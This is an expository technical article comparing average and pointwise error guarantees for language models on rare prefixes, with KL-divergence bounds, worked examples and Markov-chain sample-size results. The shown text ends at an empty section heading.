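# Average and pointwise error guarantees for sequence models on rare contexts

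## The two guarantees and the terms they use

An autoregressive sequence model is a program that takes the beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to every item that could come next. In large language models, the most familiar kind, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These models write text by drawing a token, adding it to the sequence and repeating. Researchers usually grade them by the average quality of their next-token predictions over a large body of text. But a user supplies one particular beginning and needs the prediction after it to be good. A model with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong on that beginning. Determining how far the average limits the error in a single case takes both proof and measurement.

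### Prefixes and their probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces next-word prediction with a sentence about the water of Walden Pond that breaks off after "so beautifully". The next word is likely to be "blue", "green" or "clear", not "refrigerator". The tokens up to the break are the prefix, or context, written c. The true process P is the distribution that generates the sequences, and the model Q is the learned distribution that approximates P.

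Both are distributions over whole sequences. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, define the prefix probability P(c) as the total probability of all sequences that begin with c. The probability that token x follows c is the probability of the prefix "c followed by x" divided by P(c). When these ratios are multiplied along a sequence, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the probability of the whole prefix. For example, if "the" opens a text with probability 0.05, "cat" follows it with probability 0.01, and "sat" follows "the cat" with probability 0.1, then a text begins "the cat sat" with probability 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005. A special end token closes each sequence, so including its probability in the product gives the probability of a complete text.

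*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) describes a language model as a network that turns the prefix into a list of numbers, followed by a final layer that turns that list into a positive probability for each token in the vocabulary. The model uses the same parameters for all prefixes rather than a table with an entry for each, so what it learns from common prefixes affects its predictions after rare ones, sometimes for the better and sometimes not.

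A rare prefix has a small but positive probability under the true process, whereas a zero-probability prefix never occurs. For a zero-probability prefix, the ratio above divides by zero, and there is no true continuation to compare with the model's. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, follow the usual convention that the next-token probabilities after such a prefix may be anything.

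### From local error to held-out loss

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Applied to the next token after c, it gives the local error:

d(c) = Σₓ P(x|c) · ln( P(x|c) / Q(x|c) )

The sum is over the vocabulary, and the error is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The local error is zero when the model's probabilities equal the true ones and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the model gives probability zero to a token that can occur. Final layers of the kind just described never output an exact zero, so the local error of models that use them is finite, but it can be arbitrarily large.

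Researchers can't compute d(c) for ordinary text because they don't know P. They can instead compute the negative log-probability −ln Q(x|c) of the token that came next. Its expected value is the cross-entropy, which equals the entropy of the true next-token distribution plus d(c).

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) illustrates the split of cross-entropy into entropy and error with a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Human readers are certain that "they" means the councilmen, so the entropy is zero. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators probability 1/2 each has a cross-entropy of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, all of which is error. After "the cat sat on the", however, "mat", "floor" and "couch" are all reasonable, so even a predictor that knew the true probabilities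 would have a positive loss. The exponential of the entropy, which Zucchet and colleagues call the effective support size, is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. It would be 3 here if those three words were the only options and equally likely.

The held-out loss is the average of −ln Q over test text that the model did not train on. Taking the split at every prefix and averaging gives

held-out loss = average entropy + average local error,

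up to the sampling noise of a finite test set. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies the entropy term with the Bayes-optimal loss, the loss of a predictor that already knows the true conditional probabilities. No amount of training lowers it. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) calls the entropy the irreducible loss and treats the KL divergence as the excess above it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a model that spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, always including the right one, would have a perplexity of 20.

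We cannot compute how much of a model's loss is error from the loss alone or, as Arora and Goyal point out, from the corpus. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates the losses of publicly released models to get a working value of 0.593 bits per byte for the entropy of its test text. The best reference model, Kimi-K2-Base, has a loss of 0.638 bits per byte, so about 93% of its loss is entropy if that value is right.

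The entropy figure is uncertain, though. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) gave four models increasingly long stretches of web text. The average loss kept falling out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Each average is only an upper bound on the true entropy at that length.

### The guarantees side by side

Both guarantees put a limit ε on the local error, either on its average over prefixes or on its value at each prefix. In the table, μ is the distribution the prefixes come from, which may differ between training, testing and use.

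| | Average guarantee | Pointwise guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | For one stated prefix distribution μ, the sum of μ(c)·d(c) over all prefixes is at most ε | For every prefix c with P(c) > 0, d(c) is at most ε |
| What it leaves open | Errors far above ε on prefixes with little weight under μ | Only what happens after zero-probability prefixes |
| If the prefix distribution changes | The bound may fail | The bound stands, as long as the new prefixes have P(c) > 0 |

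A pointwise guarantee implies the average one for any distribution over prefixes, but the converse does not hold. Most results about sequence models are average guarantees. For example, the main bound in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) is an expectation over both contexts and training data, so the error for a particular prefix or training sample can exceed it.

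It is easy to switch from one type of guarantee to the other without noticing. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) defines the task as giving the next-token distribution after "any prefix", which sounds pointwise, but scores a solution by a single distance between two distributions over whole sequences. That score gives little weight to prefixes that rarely occur.

A reported loss also averages over positions in the text. A text of T tokens supplies T predictions, one per position, and *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) writes the loss as a mean over sampled texts and over positions 1 to T. Each position has its own loss and entropy floor, and the floor drops as the context gets longer. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the total divergence D between P and Q over whole sequences is the sum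 of the errors d(c) over all prefixes c, each weighted by P(c). *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues, 2024) proves the rule in this form. For texts of fixed length T, the average error per token is D/T.

Averaging over positions can hide an error that is unrelated to rarity. A model could be off by 1 nat at the 500th token of every 1,000-token text and perfect elsewhere. Its average error would be only 0.001 nats, even though it would fail on every text. Scheibner and colleagues found a milder effect in real models. Three of their four models agreed almost perfectly on contexts longer than 1,000 characters, but the models differed considerably on contexts shorter than 100 characters. The training objective sums the loss over thousands of tokens, so short contexts contribute little to it.

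### A worked example with two contexts

In one example, a process has only two contexts and two possible next tokens. Context A occurs with probability 0.9999, and the model predicts perfectly after it. Context B occurs with probability 0.0001. The true next-token probabilities after B are (0.99, 0.01), but the model predicts (0.01, 0.99).

The local error on A is zero. On B it is

d(B) = 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.99) = 0.98 · ln 99 ≈ 4.50 nats,

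and the average is 0.0001 × 4.50 ≈ 0.00045 nats. An average guarantee with ε = 0.001 holds comfortably. A pointwise guarantee fails for any ε below 4.5.

An error of 0.00045 nats is hard to detect in practice. In *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, Kocur (2026) trained language models of 16 to 349 million parameters several times each, changing only the random seed, and the held-out losses of identical configurations differed by 0.0002 to 0.0088 nats. Completely fixing context B would change the loss by an amount near the bottom of that range. A test set of 10,000 independent draws would contain no examples of B about 37% of the time.

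The error can't be detected from the model's output either. The model's distribution after B favors the wrong token but has the same entropy as the true distribution, so its level of confidence is correct.

The average error of 0.00045 nats also depends on how often B comes up. The same model would have an average error of 2.25 nats if half the prefixes in use were B, and 4.5 nats if all of them were.

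Averages are still informative. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports tests of small language models under heavy compression, which tends to destroy their ability to define rare words. Across the nine most compressed versions, the rise in perplexity and the loss of definitions ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.96). Perplexity tracked the overall damage well, but because common tokens dominate it, it could not show that the models had lost this particular ability.

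### Long prefixes are rare, and prompts are chosen

A real language has far more than two contexts, and almost any long prefix is much rarer than context B because, as Cagnetta and colleagues note, the number of distinct contexts grows exponentially with their length.

In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) checked this against the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens. They took Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the corpus's cutoff date and looked up every run of n tokens. About 5% of the two-token runs were missing from the Pile, as were 98% of the ten-token runs and about 100% of the 100-token runs. A prefix that contains an unseen run is itself unseen. Overlap is higher when the test text comes from the same collection as the training text. Of the documents sampled from the Pile's own validation set, 25.0%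 share a 50-token run with the training data and 13.6% share a 100-token run. Merrill and colleagues take this as a sign of contamination, since natural overlap at such lengths should be extremely unlikely.

Long prefixes rarely repeat by chance because each token with several plausible values multiplies the number of plausible sequences, which soon exceeds the size of any corpus. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) measures a mean cross-entropy of 2.56 nats per token. At that rate, a typical 100-token prefix has a probability of around e⁻²⁵⁶, or 10⁻¹¹¹. Cross-entropy overstates entropy, so the true probability is probably higher, but even with half the exponent it would be far too small for the prefix to appear twice by chance.

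So rarity is not by itself a sign of failure. Nearly every long prefix in a test set is new to the model, and rare sequences together make up much of the probability, so a low held-out loss means that the model does well on most of them. It does not guarantee that the model does well on any particular one, because a single long prefix has almost no weight in the average.

That would matter less if prefixes always arose by chance. In the definition of D, the true process draws them, so a prefix of probability 10⁻¹¹¹ effectively never comes up again. When the prefix is a prompt, a person or another program chooses it, and can choose the same one a thousand times or search for one on which the model fails. P(c) then no longer describes how often c occurs in use, and the prompt may even be a zero-probability prefix.

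The usual way to handle prompts is to average the error over them. Amini and colleagues note that, for prompted models, researchers report the KL divergence as a mean over a corpus of prompts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats prompts as draws from a prompt distribution and weights the loss by that distribution. The same paper calls it unrealistic to assume that the training dialogues follow this distribution too, and warns that error rates may be higher when they do not. An average over prompts is a useful guarantee for someone whose prompts resemble the corpus, but the error on a single unusual prompt can still be large.

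Several kinds of evidence bear on that gap. Proofs can establish what an average bound or a given amount of data implies for one prefix, under stated assumptions. Constructed models can show that a hidden failure is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Experiments on artificial processes can measure d(c) directly, because the experimenter defines P. Measurements on large models show how real systems behave on natural text. They must use substitutes for the local error, because P is unknown and most long prefixes occur only once.

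## Proofs: what a small average implies for one prefix

The average error weights each local error d(c) by the prefix probability P(c). Because the local errors are non-negative, each d(c) is at most the average divided by P(c). A small average therefore tightly limits the error after a common prefix but barely limits the error after a rare one.

### From the chain rule to a bound for one prefix

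The total divergence D is the expected value of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over texts x from the true process. Both probabilities are products of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per position:

ln( P(x)/Q(x) ) = Σₜ ln( P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / Q(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) )

To take the expected value, group the terms by prefix. A text begins with c with probability P(c), and the token x then follows with probability P(x|c). The prefix c therefore contributes P(c) · Σₓ P(x|c) · ln(P(x|c)/Q(x|c)), which is P(c)·d(c). Adding the contributions of all prefixes gives the chain rule stated earlier:

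D = Σ P(c)·d(c)

When texts vary in length, the sum has infinitely many terms, and regrouping them takes care. Malagutti and colleagues write D as cross-entropy minus entropy and regroup each part separately. They assume that the cross-entropy is finite, so that D is never infinity minus infinity. They also point out that the weights P(c) usually add up to more than 1, because a text counts toward every prefix it begins with. D is therefore the expected error summed over a whole text, not the error per token.

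No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. Hence P(c)·d(c) ≤ D, or

d(c) ≤ D/P(c).

The same bound applies to the whole continuation after c, so it is no weaker for 500 tokens than for one. Let D_c be the KL divergence between P and Q over this continuation. By the chain rule, D_c is the sum of the local errors at c and at every longer prefix c′ that begins with c, each weighted by P(c′)/P(c). Multiplying D_c by P(c) gives part of the sum for D, so D_c ≤ D/P(c).

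The bound is tight. If Q equals P everywhere except in the next-token distribution after c, every other term is zero and d(c) is exactly D/P(c). With D = 0.1 and P(c) = 10⁻⁶, the error after c can be 100,000 nats. If only one token can follow c, the model gives that token a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. No argument that uses only D and P(c) can rule this out, so a better bound requires restricting the model or controlling something other than the mean.

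*Prediction smoothing* is an easy way to cap the local error. It mixes a share α of the uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary into each prediction. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced it for these models because its bounds on test loss require a loss with a finite range. After smoothing, every token has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss on any token is at most ln(V/α). The local error is the expected loss minus an entropy, so it has the same upper limit. For α = 0.01 and V = 50,000, the cap is ln 5,000,000, or about 15.4 nats. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses the same formula with logarithms to base 2, which would make this cap 22.3 bits.

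With D = 0.1, D/P(c) is below 15.4 only if P(c) is above about 0.0065. In the earlier example, "the" opened a text with probability 0.05 and "cat" followed it with probability 0.01. The bound is therefore informative after "the" but not after "the cat", which has probability 0.0005. For nearly every prefix longer than a word or two, the cap is the better bound. It is still weak, because an error of 15.4 nats means that the model gives a probability of one in five million to a token that is certain to come next.

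Mixing in 1% of the uniform distribution can also raise the local error at every prefix by up to −ln 0.99, about 0.01 nats. Over 1,000 tokens this could add 10 nats to D, so the comparison above takes D = 0.1 after smoothing. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) balances this increase against the cap. If the worst-case loss enters a generalization bound with weight C, a uniform share α of roughly C/(1+C) keeps the sum of the smoothed loss and the weighted cap close to its minimum.

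### How much probability the bad prefixes can have

A small average error also limits the total probability of prefixes with large errors. In texts of a fixed length, the probabilities of the prefixes ending at a given position add up to 1. If the mean local error there is 0.01 nats, and the prefixes with an error of at least a nats have total probability q, those prefixes add at least q·a to the mean. So q is at most 0.01/a, by Markov's inequality. Prefixes with an error of 1 nat or more have a total probability of at most 1%, and those with an error of 10 nats or more have at most 0.1%.

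So if the true process supplies the prefixes, the model's prediction at that position is within 1 nat of the truth at least 99% of the time. But the inequality doesn't identify the prefixes in the other 1%. They could be scattered at random, or they could be all the prefixes from texts on one specialized subject. The inequality guarantees an error within 1 nat for a particular prefix only if that prefix has a probability above 1%, and hardly any prefix is that common after the first few tokens of a text.

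The inequality also applies to one position at a time. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a 1% chance of an error of 1 nat or more at each position allows an average of ten such errors per text, and every text could contain at least one. Researchers can also measure such tail probabilities directly, as they do with the coverage profile, which is covered later with the experiments.

### Controlling more than the mean

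The argument for one prefix works for any non-negative function of the error. Suppose the mean of d(c)ᵖ at a position is at most 1, for some power p. The prefix c contributes P(c)·d(c)ᵖ to that mean, so d(c) is at most P(c)^(−1/p). If instead the mean of exp(d) is at most 2, then P(c)·exp(d(c)) ≤ 2, and d(c) is at most ln(2/P(c)). The limit is 2 rather than 1 because exp(d) is never below 1.

| Limit at the position | Bound on d(c) | Value at P(c) = 10⁻⁶ | Beats the 15.4-nat cap when P(c) is above |
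|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of d at most 1 | 1/P(c) | 1,000,000 nats | 0.065 |
| Mean of d² at most 1 | P(c)^(−1/2) | 1,000 nats | 0.0042 |
| Mean of d⁴ at most 1 | P(c)^(−1/4) | about 32 nats | 0.000018 |
| Mean of exp(d) at most 2 | ln(2/P(c)) | about 14.5 nats | 0.0000004 |

The choice of moment matters far more than the constant. At P(c) = 10⁻⁶, reducing the limit on the mean from 1 to 0.01 still leaves a bound of 10,000 nats, whereas limiting the exponential moment gives 14.5 nats. But even logarithmic growth is too fast for long prefixes. A typical 100-token prefix has probability around 10⁻¹¹¹, so the last row gives 256 nats, and the cap is again the better bound.

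Training lowers the average loss, so it directly controls only the mean. If no error exceeds M, then the mean of d² is at most M times the mean of d. But the resulting bound on d(c) is the geometric mean of M and the ordinary bound, so it is never tighter than the smaller of the two. A useful limit on a higher moment requires some further fact about the model or how it learned. Bayesian mixtures, for example, have a logarithmic bound for reasons specific to them, which are explained later.

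### When the prefixes come from another distribution

Putting all the weight on one prefix is an extreme case of changing the prefix distribution. Let R be the distribution of prefixes in use, at the same position as before. The simplest bound is that the mean error under R is at most the mean error under P times the largest value of R(c)/P(c). If no prefix is more than 1,000 times as common in use as under the true process, the mean error in use is at most 1,000 times the mean error under P.

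Results of this type are called change-of-measure inequalities. Ohnishi and Honorio (2020), in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, collect many of them and add new ones. One uses the chi-square divergence χ², which is the sum of R(c)²/P(c) over all prefixes, minus 1:

mean of d under R ≤ √( (1 + χ²) · mean of d² under P )

Another is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which uses the KL divergence between R and P:

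mean of d under R ≤ KL(R‖P) + ln( mean of exp(d) under P )

If R puts all its weight on c, then the largest ratio and 1 + χ² both equal 1/P(c), and KL(R‖P) is ln(1/P(c)). The three inequalities then become the first, second and last rows of the table above. The other powers follow in the same way from a more general inequality that Ohnishi and Honorio prove for α-divergences, a family that includes χ².

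The largest ratio is a crude measure, because a single prefix can make it huge. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) uses a bound that avoids this for errors with a cap M. Choose any threshold t. Where R(c)/P(c) is at most t, the error counts at most t times as much as under P. Where the ratio is higher, assume the worst and charge the full M:

mean of d under R ≤ M · R(ratio above t) + t · mean of d under P

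Two examples show how much the kind of change matters. In both, suppose that under P the mean of d is 0.01, the mean of d² is 0.001, the mean of exp(d) is 1.02, and M is 15.4. In the first, all prompts concern a subject that accounts for 0.1% of true prefixes, and they occur in the same relative proportions as under P. In the second, 99.9% of prompts still follow P, but the other 0.1% are copies of a single prefix c with P(c) = 10⁻⁶.

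| Bound on the mean error in use | All prompts on one subject | 0.1% of prompts are one rare prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 10 nats | 10 nats |
| Chi-square | 1 nat | 0.045 nats |
| Donsker–Varadhan | 6.9 nats | 0.026 nats |
| Threshold and cap | 10 nats | 0.025 nats |

The largest ratio is about 1,000 in both cases, so the simplest bound is about the same for both. The other three bounds show that a few copies of a rare prefix can hardly affect the mean, however badly the model does on that prefix. This protects a service operator who cares about average quality, but not the person who sent the rare prompt.

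No bound is best in every case. The chi-square bound is tightest for the single subject, but only because the example assumes a small mean of d². The Donsker–Varadhan bound is never below KL(R‖P), which is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats here, and equals it for a perfect model. Applying the inequality to λd with λ above 1 and dividing by λ shrinks that term, but requires an upper bound on the mean of exp(λd). If R includes prefixes with zero probability under P, the largest ratio, χ² and KL(R‖P) are all infinite.

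Local errors cannot cancel in an average, because none is negative. Measures of calibration, which compare stated probabilities with actual frequencies, don't always have this property. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* measures miscalibration by rescaling the model's probabilities with one parameter shared by all prompts and computing how fast the average loss over the prompt distribution changes. Each prompt adds a positive or negative term, so a model that is overconfident on one group of prompts and underconfident on another could score near zero. A change in the mix of prompts would then reveal the miscalibration on both groups.

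A pointwise guarantee makes all of this unnecessary. If d(c) ≤ ε for every prefix with P(c) > 0, then for any R over such prefixes

Σ R(c)·d(c) ≤ ε · Σ R(c) = ε.

Conversely, if the average is at most ε for every R, then it is at most ε for the R that puts all its weight on c, so d(c) ≤ ε. A pointwise guarantee is therefore the same as an average guarantee that holds under every prefix distribution.

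### Unprompted generation

An average is enough when the model writes a text from the beginning without a prompt. The relevant measure is the total variation distance between P and Q: the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probabilities that P and Q give to the set. Pinsker's inequality limits it:

total variation ≤ √(D/2)

The probability that a whole text has a given property, such as containing a factual error, is at most √(D/2) higher for the model's texts than for true texts. The average of any score between 0 and 1 also differs by at most √(D/2) between the two. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) uses this step to turn its bounds on D into bounds on the quality of generated sequences. Because of the square root, D must be very small for the limit to be tight. D = 0.1 allows a difference of 22 percentage points, and a limit of one point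 requires D = 0.0002.

A huge error after one rare prefix does little harm here because the model rarely generates that prefix. In the tight example above, P and Q agree except on texts that begin with c, which have probability one in a million. Their total variation distance is therefore at most 0.000001, even though the local error after c is 100,000 nats. The bound from Pinsker's inequality is more than 200,000 times larger than this distance, because the KL divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for a true token approaches zero, while that token can add at most its true probability to the total variation distance.

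When c is given as a prompt, the model no longer has to generate it by chance. Pinsker's inequality still holds for the continuation, with D_c in place of D, but all we know about D_c is that it is at most D/P(c). The bound on total variation becomes √(D/(2P(c))), which is below 1 only if P(c) exceeds D/2. For D = 0.1, the prompt must open more than one text in twenty. If the prompts come from a fixed distribution, the average total variation over prompts is at most the square root of half the average D_c, so the guarantee still holds on average over prompts.

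### Small errors over long texts

The total divergence D adds up over positions, so the guarantee for unprompted text weakens with length. An average error of 0.01 nats per token gives D = 10 over 1,000 tokens, and Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation by √(10/2) ≈ 2.24. Total variation can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless from 200 tokens onward, where D reaches 2.

The weakness isn't only in the inequality, because even a small error after every prefix can leave whole sequences easy to tell apart. Suppose that the true process tosses a fair coin 1,000 times, and that the model's coin lands heads with probability 0.57. The local error is about 0.01 nats after every prefix, so a pointwise guarantee holds with ε = 0.01. But the true process produces about 500 heads and the model about 570, with a standard deviation of about 16 in both cases. Someone who attributes sequences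 with more than 535 heads to the model, and the rest to the true process, will be right almost 99% of the time.

*Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026) reports a measured effect of this kind. The experiment replaces some layers of a language model with approximations that slightly disturb its output at every token. Before any retraining, accuracy fell by a relative 3% on GSM8K, school mathematics problems with answers of about 1,500 tokens, and by 41% on AIME25, competition problems with answers of about 16,000 tokens. A constant risk of going wrong at each token, between 2 and 4 in 100,000, fits both figures. That risk rose when more layers were replaced and fell when the approximation was finer. The competition problems are also harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, but the estimated risk stayed in the same range on most of the benchmarks.

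One way to avoid the growth with length is to look at a limited stretch of text. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider a test that sees a true prefix and the next k tokens, and has to tell whether those tokens are real or come from the model. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it raises an alarm on the model's tokens and on real ones, averaged over positions and over prefixes from the true process. For texts of T tokens,

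advantage ≤ √( k·D / (2T) ).

The proof applies Pinsker's inequality after each prefix and averages the results. The chain rule splits the divergence over each k-token window into per-token errors, and each of these errors counts in at most k windows. The bound therefore depends on the length of the text only through the error per token, D/T. At 0.01 nats per token, the advantage is at most 0.07 for windows of one token, 0.22 for ten tokens and 0.71 for a hundred.

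Cao and Vempala also prove a result that doesn't require D to be small. It concerns recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Suppose a small network can tell the model's k-token stretches from real ones with advantage a. Making the stretches it identifies as the model's less probable would then lower the model's loss by at least a²/(4k) per token, and a slightly larger model could include that correction. So if training a slightly larger model to the lowest possible loss doesn't lower the loss by that much, no small network can tell the stretches apart with that advantage. With probability at least 0.9, trying two model sizes is enough to find a model for which this holds. The model size needed depends on k, a and the size of the distinguishing network, but not on the length of the text.

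The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss for a given size, and the resulting model's running time can grow exponentially with k. The guarantee is also an average over prefixes drawn from the true process, so a model can pass every such test and still fail after one rare prompt.

### When no candidate model is exactly right

The effect of length also depends on whether the true process is among the models that training can reach. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats the case where it is. Training picks the model with the lowest loss from K candidates, using N independent texts. With probability at least 1 − η,

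squared Hellinger distance between P and Q ≤ 2 ln(K/η) / N.

The squared Hellinger distance is the sum over whole texts of (√P − √Q)². For any score between 0 and 1, its square root limits the difference between the average under P and the average under Q, just as total variation does. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the texts, so learning long texts is no harder than learning short ones if the number of candidates stays the same. With K = e¹⁰⁰⁰, a million texts and η = 0.01, the average score of the model's texts is within 0.045 of the true average. But it takes only about 1,440 bits to specify one of that many candidates. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, ln K is about 11 billion, and the bound falls below 1 only with more than 22 billion texts.

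In natural language, the true process is almost certainly not among the candidates. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error from training can then grow with the sequence length T. It constructs cases in which the best candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of at most ε² from the truth, but the candidate with the lowest loss has one of order ε²·T, until it reaches a constant. If ε² is 0.0001 and T is 1,000, training can select a candidate with a squared distance of roughly 0.1 when another candidate has one of at most 0.0001.

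Changing the loss doesn't remove this factor. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every method that minimizes a sum of per-token losses can lose a factor of order T. A known estimator loses only a constant factor, so the data contain enough information. But that estimator is impractical because it has to solve a minimization and a maximization problem together. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor close to constant for one simple class of models. With a two-token vocabulary, efficient algorithms can reduce the factor from T to T/k for any fixed k.

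Xu and colleagues prove that, when error is measured in KL divergence, D for the trained model is at most a constant times D for the best candidate, plus an error from limited data. The constant does not depend on length. The error from limited data grows in proportion to T and shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and they prove that no method can avoid the growth. They attribute the difference between KL divergence and squared Hellinger distance to the chain rule, which is exact for KL divergence, whereas the sum of the local squared Hellinger distances can be up to T times the distance between whole texts.

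The two results are compatible because the KL divergence of the best candidate usually grows with length, so a constant multiple of it grows too. More data can offset the error that comes from limited data, but not the error that comes from having no correct candidate. The proof of the KL result also needs the pointwise assumption that the logarithm of P(x|c)/Q(x|c) stays below a fixed limit for every candidate at every prefix. Smoothing guarantees this, and in the example with 50,000 tokens the limit is again 15.4 nats.

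Limited computing power can also rule out a good model. Cao and Vempala give the example prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can easily generate such texts by choosing the primes and then multiplying them. A language model has to start from the product, and if factoring is as hard as most researchers assume, it will fail once the numbers are large enough. Arnon and colleagues describe exactly when this happens. An efficient program that writes one token at a time can get close to the true process in KL divergence only if the next tokens don't look much more random to efficient observers than they really are. The limit doesn't depend on the training method, because it holds even for a designer who knows P completely.

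Such a failure can have almost no effect on the average. If one text in 100,000 states the factorization of a large number, and the model's error on the factors is 100 nats, these texts add 0.001 nats to D. Each large number makes a different prompt, and each prompt is far rarer than these texts as a group.

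## Sample-size theorems: rare states, facts seen once and groups of prompts

The bounds so far take an average error as given and use it to limit the error after one prefix. Sample-size theorems instead give the smallest error that any learning method can guarantee from n training observations, so they can distinguish errors caused by too little data from errors caused by a poor model.

### Average and worst-state error in Markov chains

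A Markov chain moves among k states, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A learner can therefore ignore all of a prefix except its last state, and has k next-state distributions to estimate. The stationary probability of a state is the share of time the chain spends there in the long run. A state with a small stationary probability corresponds to a rare prefix.

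*On Learning Markov Chains* (Hao, Orlitsky and Pichapati, 2018) considers a learner given one run of n states. The learner's *prediction risk* is its expected local error at the state where the run ends. Its *estimation risk* is its expected local error at the worst of the chain's k states. The theorems for both risks concern the hardest chain in a given class.

A learner that simply counts transitions gives probability zero to any transition missing from the run, and its local error is infinite if that transition can occur. The add-constant estimator avoids this by adding a constant β to every count:

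estimated probability of j after i = (Nᵢⱼ + β) / (Nᵢ + kβ)

Here Nᵢⱼ is the number of times j followed i, and Nᵢ is the number of transitions from i. If the run never visited a state, the estimated probability of moving from it to any given next state is 1/k.

If states may be arbitrarily rare, the estimation risk is ln k for every sample size. For any run length, some chain in the class has a state so rare that the run almost certainly misses it. The run then gives no information about what follows that state, so a uniform guess is the safest choice. If the true chain always moves from there to the same next state, the uniform guess has a local error of ln k, which is 2.30 nats with 10 states.

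More data helps only if there is a limit on rarity. Let π* be the smallest stationary probability, and suppose that every transition has at least some fixed positive probability. For large n, Hao and colleagues show that the worst-state error is about (k−1)/(2nπ*), while the average error, weighted by the stationary probabilities, is about k(k−1)/(2n). For k = 10, π* = 10⁻⁴ and n = 10⁶,

worst state: 9 / (2 · 10⁶ · 10⁻⁴) = 0.045 nats

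average: 90 / (2 · 10⁶) = 0.000045 nats.

The worst-state error is 1,000 times the average. The run visits the rare state about 100 times, and 0.045 nats is the usual error when estimating a distribution over 10 outcomes from 100 independent draws. The other roughly 999,900 observations don't reduce this error, because nothing connects the states. Reducing the worst-state error to 0.001 nats would take 45 million observations.

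A state with stationary probability πᵢ has an error of about (k−1)/(2nπᵢ). Weighted by πᵢ, every state adds the same amount, (k−1)/(2n), to the average, so the average doesn't show that rare states have larger errors. Dividing the average error by π*, as in the bound D/P(c), gives an upper bound of 0.45 nats on the error at the rare state. The actual error is a tenth of that because the other nine states contribute nine tenths of the average.

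A better estimator would not help much. *Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space* (2018) proves its lower bound with chains that differ only at one state of probability p*. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between runs of two such chains is at most p* times the length of the run times the divergence at that state. If the chains differ by 0.1 nats at a state with p* = 10⁻⁶, the divergence between runs of a million steps is at most 0.1 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, any method for deciding which of two equally likely chains produced such a run is then right at most 61% of the time.

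### Why prediction escapes rare states

Prediction risk includes the error at a state only when the run ends there. A run rarely ends at a rare state, so even a large error there adds little to this risk. Estimation risk includes that error in full, even if the run never visited the state.

Han, Jana and Wu (2022), in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, determine the prediction risk up to a constant factor. For three or more states, and n larger than some multiple of k², it is

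(k²/n) · ln(n/k²).

For k = 10 and n = 10⁶, this is 0.00092 nats times the unknown constant. The formula doesn't contain π* and holds even for chains with arbitrarily rare states, where the estimation risk stays at 2.30 nats. One method that achieves the rate applies the add-one estimator to the most recent t observations, for every t from 1 to n, and averages the resulting predictions.

This result also corrects an earlier upper bound on prediction risk by Hao and colleagues, which was of order k² · ln ln n / n. Han and colleagues point out that its proof implicitly assumes that the chain mixes, meaning that its dependence on past states fades fast enough for transition counts to settle near their expected values. For reversible chains, the spectral gap measures how fast this dependence fades. It is 0 for a chain that never moves and 1 for independent draws. Without a mixing assumption,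 the factor ln ln n is correct only for two states. The hard cases with three or more states have gaps of order 1/n, so the chain can stay in one part of the state space for much of the run, leaving little data about the rest. When the gap is not too small, the risk is of order k²/n, without the logarithmic factor.

The same criticism applies to the proof of the estimation bound, but it matters less there because a minimum probability for every transition already ensures that the chain mixes.

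A chosen prompt can correspond to any state, however rare, so only a bound on estimation risk covers it.

### Longer contexts and shared structure

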